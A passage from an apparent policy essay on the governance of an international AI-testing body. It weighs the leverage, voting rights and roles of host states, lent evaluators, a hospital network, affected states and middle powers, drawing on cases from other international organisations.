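A host might threaten to close its cluster unless the controlling states lowered their tariffs on its exports. By the account above, a threat to leave for good would not be credible, because the tariffs would remain after the host left. A threat to shut down temporarily is more dangerous. If a month's pause costs the host $2 million and the controlling states $10 million, those states may prefer to give the host a small trade concession.

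In a more alarming case, an approver secretly finds a way around the locks on its own chips, then refuses to sign updates for everyone else, so that its rivals' chips stop while its own keep running. Letting a majority of approvers grant extensions would protect the rivals as long as enough other approvers were willing to sign.

Spare capacity at another site is the best safeguard against a pause by the host. The agreement should also give the host rights only over how its own site is used, and allow a sudden pause only for physical danger or a breach of the agreement. A host that paused for any other reason could lose its payments and its key until testing resumed.

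Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the power to halt the whole system might help weaker parties obtain a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules. That is a reasonable case for giving them some leverage, but a shutdown is a poor form of leverage because it interrupts the tests that protect everyone, including people in the weaker states.

### Oversight that stops when a contributor leaves

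A notice period gives the controlling states time to find a replacement. In the earlier example, replacing the host took 18 months. If the states started looking as soon as the host gave notice, a 12-month notice period would cut their loss from $240 million to $120 million. That is still more than the $100 million cost of giving way, so they would give way unless the notice period was longer than 14 months. Long notice therefore protects testing but reduces the host's leverage, and a host should ask for something in exchange, such as the right to approve new uses of its site.

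Notice does little good if the host breaks the agreement, so the body also needs copies of its tests at another site and enough spare capacity to run the most urgent ones. Evaluators should document their methods well enough for successors to continue the work. A hospital that keeps its own records could promise to let the body finish tests already under way and repeat earlier ones for a year.

The members must also decide whether developers can release models that nobody can test. If untested models have to wait, developers press their governments to settle the dispute, which gives the contributor a lot of leverage. If developers can release them after 30 days, the delay costs the controlling states much less. Suppose their monthly loss falls from $10 million to $2 million. The host's departure would then cost them $96 million (2 × 18 + 60), slightly less than giving way, so they would let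 the host leave.

If models can be released untested whenever the oversight body is unable to test them, a state with dangerous products could provoke the host into leaving and then release whatever it liked. A safer default is to hold back any model above a stated level of capability until the body can test it, while allowing security fixes to models already in use. This gives a contributor more power to disrupt testing by withdrawing, so it is best combined with a long notice period and a spare testing site.

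## Whether contributing justifies a say

A state that can close a testing cluster may be able to bargain for a say, but that does not show it deserves one. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe a recurring dispute in international organisations, in which rich states demand more power because they pay more and poor states reply that all sovereign states are equal. Neither argument quite fits a host state or a hospital network, which may supply something essential and still be far weaker than the two states in control.

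### Arguments for a say

The argument from fairness is strongest for the host. Its residents live near a building that a hostile state might spy on or attack, and the danger depends on what the controlling states decide to test there. If those who bear the risks of a decision should have a say in it, the host should have a say in what runs at its site.

A critic could reply that the host volunteered and can ask for payment, and that a landlord who accepts a fair rent does not get to run the tenant's business. This is convincing for risks that both sides understood when they signed, but not if the controlling states later bring in military models, because the host never accepted that risk. Similarly, India had not sent troops to Sierra Leone for the tasks that the Security Council added later. Fairness therefore supports a say over changes in how the site is used, but gives little support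 for a say over the pass mark for a medical test. The state that lends evaluators has a weaker claim, since it mainly gives up salaries and staff time. At the hospital network, the risk falls on patients, so the claim belongs at least partly to them rather than to the managers.

Evaluators have a better argument based on what they know. They learn things about models and tests that the controlling states do not know, and decisions improve when the people making them have this knowledge. That is a reason to have evaluators in the room during drafting, because advice is no use after the decision, and nobody can comment in advance on a compromise that negotiators have not yet devised. The argument does not extend to a vote, since evaluators can inform a decision without voting on it, as an expert witness informs a jury without joining it.

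In a survey cited by Forethought, people who worked at international organisations tended to think them more legitimate, and better at solving problems, where diplomats deliberated more. They thought organisations that decided by consensus were worse at solving problems. These are only perceptions, but they give some support to a design in which evaluators can discuss thresholds but not veto them.

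A say may also keep contributions coming. This reason holds only if the body cannot work without outside resources and contributors with no influence would leave or send their least useful staff. The record mostly contradicts the second condition, since non-members kept joining EU missions, and states kept hosting test-ban stations, without votes. Offering access can also attract contributions while conceding less than a say would. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a "contribution-for-access" principle for a joint AI effort by states other than the United States and China. Members that supply money, technology, energy or data would get matching rights to shared infrastructure and intellectual property. Major allocations would need a supermajority, and professionals would make the technical decisions.

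Access may be enough to keep a contributor in ordinary times but not in a crisis. India and Jordan left Sierra Leone after a dispute over the mandate and consultation, and more generous access to shared equipment would probably not have settled it. But this is an argument that giving contributors a say is prudent, not that they deserve one, and it is strongest for those who are hardest to replace.

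The evaluators' government can also argue from responsibility. If its staff pass a model that later helps someone attack a power grid, the public will blame them, even if they thought the threshold was too loose. Nobody should have to answer for a decision they had no part in, so the government should help set the threshold. But the same premises equally support not holding the government responsible for it. A published record of who set the threshold and who declined to endorse it would help limit the government's responsibility without adding votes. The record would not clear the government completely, because it knew about the threshold and left its evaluators in place. The government needs a way to dissent publicly and a practical way to leave, and a vote it expects to lose provides only the first.

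The remaining argument for a say is that the controlling states may prefer to ignore some findings. Normally each would check the other, since each gains when the other's model fails. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) similarly predicts that competition for markets will limit collusion between Washington and Beijing. But the same dangerous capability might turn up in models from both countries just before release, and then neither government would want to act. Someone else would need to be able to make them respond.

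Contributors are not obviously the right people to challenge the controlling states over evaluation findings. They depend on those states for access to models, and some hope to build AI industries of their own, so a court or an independent auditor might be more neutral. But an outsider cannot object to a finding it has not heard of, and the evaluators hear of findings first. They could be given the right to demand a written answer within 14 days and to publish a summary if none arrives. The controlling states would have to explain themselves but would not have to act.

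### Arguments against

A contributor might give resources to buy control. Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, compiled data on more than 60 international organisations and found that tying votes to payments favours the rich in two ways. Relative to the size of their economies, the poorest fifth of countries pay about 26 times as much as the richest fifth for 1% of the votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). High-income countries hold about 70% of the votes. About 67% of IMF lending went to countries aligned with the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, although these borrowers had only 6% of the developing world's population. At the United Nations, where payments and votes are less closely linked, only about 20% of funds went to countries aligned with the permanent members of the Security Council.

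The researchers warn that the association is consistent but does not strictly prove cause. For example, governments may move closer to the G7 because they hope for a loan. An AI body should still expect something similar, because a state that paid for most of the tests could steer them towards its rivals' models and away from its own. The objection applies to votes that grow with contributions, but much less to a fixed right such as a host's veto over new uses of its site, because lending a second cluster would not give the host a veto over anyone else's site.

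Evaluators might also lose their independence if they helped set policy. A person who chose a threshold has a reason to report that it works. If she also votes on what to do about a failed AI model, her government may press her for a result that suits its vote. Her defenders can reply that somebody has to design the tests, and that expertise makes results harder to distort. A theoretical model by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026) supports the point about expertise. In the model, a more expert secretariat "shades" its recommendations less, and the dominant state gets less political value from a larger share of the votes. But if the secretariat becomes too expert, states no longer find it worthwhile to take part. Expert evaluators may therefore protect a body from pressure but, if they are too expert, discourage the most powerful states from joining it.

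The danger to evaluators' independence depends on the decision. They already influence thresholds whenever they explain what a test can measure, and few people would want them to stop. Letting them vote on whether to suspend a particular model is riskier, because they would both present the evidence and judge it.

Each additional party that sees a finding could leak it. If each party independently had a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would rise from about 4% with two parties to almost 10% with five. Defenders of a say can point out that the evaluators already know the finding, so consulting them doesn't spread it further. The host and the hospital can also decide on uses of their resources without seeing any results. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to exclude contributors in general, but a good reason to keep the host and the hospital out of urgent discussions about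 how a model could help an attacker.

### The cost of deciding and the risk of exploitation

The objection that more voices mean slower decisions covers only one side of a wider trade-off, which Posner and Sykes describe in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*. When a voting rule requires more states to agree, decisions take more time and more concessions, but fewer states can be outvoted, so each runs less risk that the others will exploit it. If *D*(*k*) measures the time and concessions needed to get *k* parties to agree, and *E*(*k*) is the expected loss to those who are outvoted, the best rule sets *k* to minimize *D*(*k*) + *E*(*k*).

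In the example from the opening section, suppose that the two controlling states, the host, the evaluators' government and the hospital network each have a 90% chance of favouring any proposed threshold, and that their views are independent.

| Who must agree | Chance that a proposal passes | Chance that it passes if the host objects |
|---|---|---|
| Both controlling states | 81% | 81% |
| All five parties | 59% | 0% |
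| Any four of the five | 92% | 66% |
| Both controlling states and two of the three contributors | 79% | 66% |

If all five must agree, the host can never be outvoted, but about 40% of proposals fail. If each attempt took nine weeks and the parties started over after each failure, they would need about 15 weeks on average to adopt a threshold, compared with 11 weeks for the controlling states alone. More voters do not always mean more delay, since more proposals pass when any four can decide than when the controlling states decide alone. That happens only because neither controlling state then has a veto, and neither would be likely to accept losing it.

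Under the last rule, the controlling states keep their vetoes and lose only about two proposals in a hundred. The rule does little for the host when the host objects alone. But a proposal that harms one contributor may well harm all three, and together they could always stop it. A rule like this therefore protects contributors much better against harms they share than against harms to only one of them.

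The right balance also depends on the decision. Delay is most harmful after a dangerous finding, so few parties should have to agree to a response. A change of mandate can usually wait and can do a contributor lasting harm, so the case for wide agreement is stronger.

Posner and Sykes blame the difficulty of designing a good rule more than they blame great powers or weak international law. They think quadratic voting could solve the problem in theory. Members would buy votes, and the total price would rise with the square of the number bought, so ten votes would cost 100 times as much as one. A member could then spend heavily on the few questions that mattered most to it. They concede that the idea may be too unusual for early use, and if members paid in money it would still favour the rich.

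### Which organisations choose which rules

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations. According to Forethought's summary, about 45% used majority voting, 35% required unanimity and 20% weighted their votes. Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. Weighted votes are common in development banks and in bodies that manage trade in a commodity, where members can easily measure contributions or exports. Most UN agencies, international courts and human rights bodies use majority voting.

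The founding members' level of democracy made no significant difference. Tallberg and Vikberg (2024), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, set out to explain why earlier studies also found limited support for the expectation that democracies and autocracies design different organisations. An AI body shared by the United States and China would not necessarily need unusual rules just because only one of them is a democracy.

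Some founders of international organizations gave a state the voting rule it wanted so that it would join. Blake and Payton describe how Australia, the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, asked for unanimity so that the other founders could not outvote it, and they agreed. By contrast, Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the deep ocean floor, because developing countries refused weighted voting.

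An AI verification body would be small and concerned with security, so on this record its founders would probably insist on unanimity among themselves. States in this position have tended to want unanimity, but the record does not show that it would work well. The data cover members' voting rights, so they reveal little about contributors without full membership. The bauxite case suggests that a contributor should ask for its rights before it joins, when the founders still need its agreement.

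### People who are affected but contribute nothing

Contribution may be the wrong basis for a say. A country with no AI institute and no spare chips might run its health service on American or Chinese models. If a loose threshold lets a dangerous model through, that country's patients may suffer as much as anyone's, but the country has no claim as a contributor because it has given the oversight body nothing. Political theorists call the alternative the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a part in making it.

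*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) contrasts a G7 meeting of national leaders and technology executives with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which all 193 member states established. The Jakarta Post makes a similar complaint about Southeast Asia, which is about to use American and Chinese systems in finance, logistics and public administration but has no seat in the two countries' talks. Some of the region's governments also have little ability to test advanced models. A rule that gave a say in return for contributions would leave these governments out because of that limitation, which is also why they need protection.

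Druschke and Nievas compare the IMF's rules with national democracy, in which people pay taxes according to their means but have one vote each. From 1865 to 1911, Sweden instead gave people votes according to their taxes, property and income, and in some municipalities a single voter had more than half the votes. Few people would defend that system today, and the researchers see the IMF's rules as an international version of it.

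Defenders of contributors can reply that advanced AI affects almost everyone, so the principle would bring some 190 states into every decision, and a body that large might never agree on a threshold. They can also say that a contributor has shown it is willing to give something up for safety, not just ask for it. The large number of states is a good reason to let them elect representatives, as in the regional seats of the test-ban treaty, but not to leave them out. A country that has no chips to lend cannot show its willingness that way.

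The objection seems right about thresholds. Everyone who might encounter a dangerous model has a stake in the threshold, and hosting a cluster does not give a state a larger stake. The objection is less convincing about the contributed resources. The hospital has a far stronger claim than a distant country to decide who may use its patients' records, as does the host to decide whether military models may run on its territory.

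### The dispute over middle powers

Middle powers are states such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, which have considerable resources but cannot match the United States or China in AI. They are the most likely contributors to an oversight body. In 2026 they received conflicting advice on whether to ask for a say in how the two leading countries govern AI.

Their dependence became obvious in June. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen countries, and less than two weeks later the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access. Brookings adds that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended its models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

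Some people, including the 22 leaders who called for a UN-backed institution, concluded that middle powers need a seat beside the United States and China. The Tribune urges India, which did not sign the leaders' statement, to use its leverage now. Washington and Beijing have not yet settled what counts as an "incident" or a "capability threshold", and once they have, they may present their definitions to everyone else as fact. Contributors to UN operations usually spoke too late, which supports this advice. But Washington may refuse. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes President Trump telling Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation".

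Others want middle powers to build national strength first. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks they can't realistically steer AI development in the United States or China from outside. He sees no way that Washington would let another country dictate its AI policy, and he warns that safety advocates lose influence at home when they ask their governments to use scarce leverage on a global cause. He wants advocates to work on defences against misuse and on economic plans instead. A middle power that gained strength this way might influence AI development later. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, similarly argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using advanced AI in their governments and economies.

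Winter-Levy recommends finding a position in the AI supply chain that others cannot easily do without. Such a position would be valuable in almost every future the article considers, and most valuable where progress is fast and the best models are far ahead of cheap alternatives, because Washington would then have the most reason to restrict access. Chatham House advises countries to concentrate on one or two specialist niches and to trade what they are good at for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. It thinks the most coherent course for many countries is to align with one of the two great powers.

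Testing expertise could be such a niche. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* lists safety capability among the assets Britain could turn into leverage. But Britain's institute already had that capability in September, when the White House asked for its own review before British tests. A contract with a developer would be more reliable than goodwill, but the developer cannot guarantee access its government may forbid.

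Gideon Rachman doubts that middle powers can act together well enough to escape their dependence. In his column, published in English in The Straits Times as *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), he says smaller nations are already "dangerously dependent". In the full text, published in Búsqueda as *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*, he gives some credit to joint efforts, such as Europe's financing of Ukraine after American money stopped. But he points out that Europeans seeking a place in talks to end that war propose to send five governments and two EU institutions, while each of the other parties sends a president or a foreign minister. Outside Europe, it is even less clear who would speak for the middle powers.

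The United States and China also draw middle powers into separate groups. By November, the American-led Pax Silica initiative on AI supply chains had 26 signatories and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had 37 members, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. Brookings describes a draft American letter telling partners they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is not known whether Washington sent the letter, but the wording is broad enough to cover even a group of middle powers that has no connection to China.

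Smaller groups may do better. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that India, France and Japan combine their talent, electricity and hardware and threaten to switch to other technology if the United States restricts access. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India and argues that each gains influence by hedging, aligning selectively and mediating between rival rules, none of which requires a united bloc. Cooperation would be easier still for contributors to a single oversight body, because a host and an evaluators' government could jointly demand early drafts without agreeing on trade or Ukraine.

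Much of the dispute is about timing. If Washington and Beijing fix their definitions within a year or two, countries that take a decade to build leverage will be too late to change them. Countries that used their leverage to get a seat will have gained very little if the talks produce nothing definite.

### Who should have which role

The table gives one possible allocation for the body in the opening section. It uses the five roles defined there and adds a column for affected states that contribute nothing. The two controlling states make every decision in the table except those on test methods, subject to the rights shown. An asterisk marks a cell on which reasonable designers would disagree.

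| Decision | Host | Evaluators' government | Hospital network | Affected states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Associated* | Associated | Consulted | Consulted* |
| Thresholds | Consulted | Consulted* | Consulted | Consulted* |
| Test methods | Consulted | Voting* | Consulted | Consulted |
| Response to a dangerous finding | Informed | Consulted* | Informed | Informed* |
| Use of the contributed resource | Able to block | Able to block | Able to block* | Informed |

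A new mandate could make the host's site more dangerous and change the lent evaluators' work, so both governments should be able to join the decision formally or publicly decline. The host's veto over the use of its site already covers the main danger. Some designers would also let it block a new mandate, but that general veto would make it a controlling party. The hospital should be able to explain what would happen if the body dropped medical tests, though its formal endorsement would matter little politically. Affected states deserve a hearing because the mandate determines which dangers the body looks for. Anyone who fully accepts the all-affected principle would give them votes through elected regional seats, which would be fairer but much harder to get the controlling states to accept.

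Everyone should be able to comment on thresholds before the first draft. The host has no stronger claim here than other affected states, and the hospital's knowledge matters mainly for medical tests. The evaluators know most, but their government gets no vote because its staff must apply the result impartially. A designer less worried about independence might let that government associate itself with thresholds. The case for giving affected states elected votes is strongest here, since they would suffer if a threshold were too loose.

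Test methods are the best subject for a contributor's vote, because evaluators have the relevant knowledge and the body can usually correct a mistake by running the test again. The evaluators should vote alongside the body's technical staff, not diplomats from their government. Forethought notes that states accepted majority votes in the technical unions of the nineteenth century partly because the questions were narrow and the delegates were experts. Designers could object that the choice of method can decide a result, as a token limit can. One solution is to treat any change that would reverse an earlier result as a change of threshold. The host should advise on what its hardware can run, and the hospital on whether a case is realistic, but a hospital with a vote might favour an AI supplier it works with. Affected states can comment in writing, and speakers of less common languages may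 notice errors that others miss.

After a dangerous finding, speed and secrecy matter more. The host needs a warning if the finding makes its site a target, and the hospital needs one if patients are at risk, but neither has special knowledge of how to respond. The evaluators should explain how certain they are, and their government should have the right to a written answer. A designer who expected the controlling states to suppress findings might let the evaluators suspend a model for 14 days, though this would make them somewhat less independent. Affected states need to know enough to protect their own systems. How soon they should be told is debatable, because an early warning can also help attackers. The body might send a general alert at once and the technical details after a fix is available.

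Each contributor should be able to block a new use of what it supplies, but not a use it has already agreed to. The host would decide on new kinds of work at its site, and the evaluators' government would decide on new tasks for its staff. The hospital's veto is more doubtful because the records concern its patients. Some designers would give that veto to a patients' group or a privacy regulator instead. Affected states only need to know what the body uses, so they can see whose patients and languages its tests leave out.
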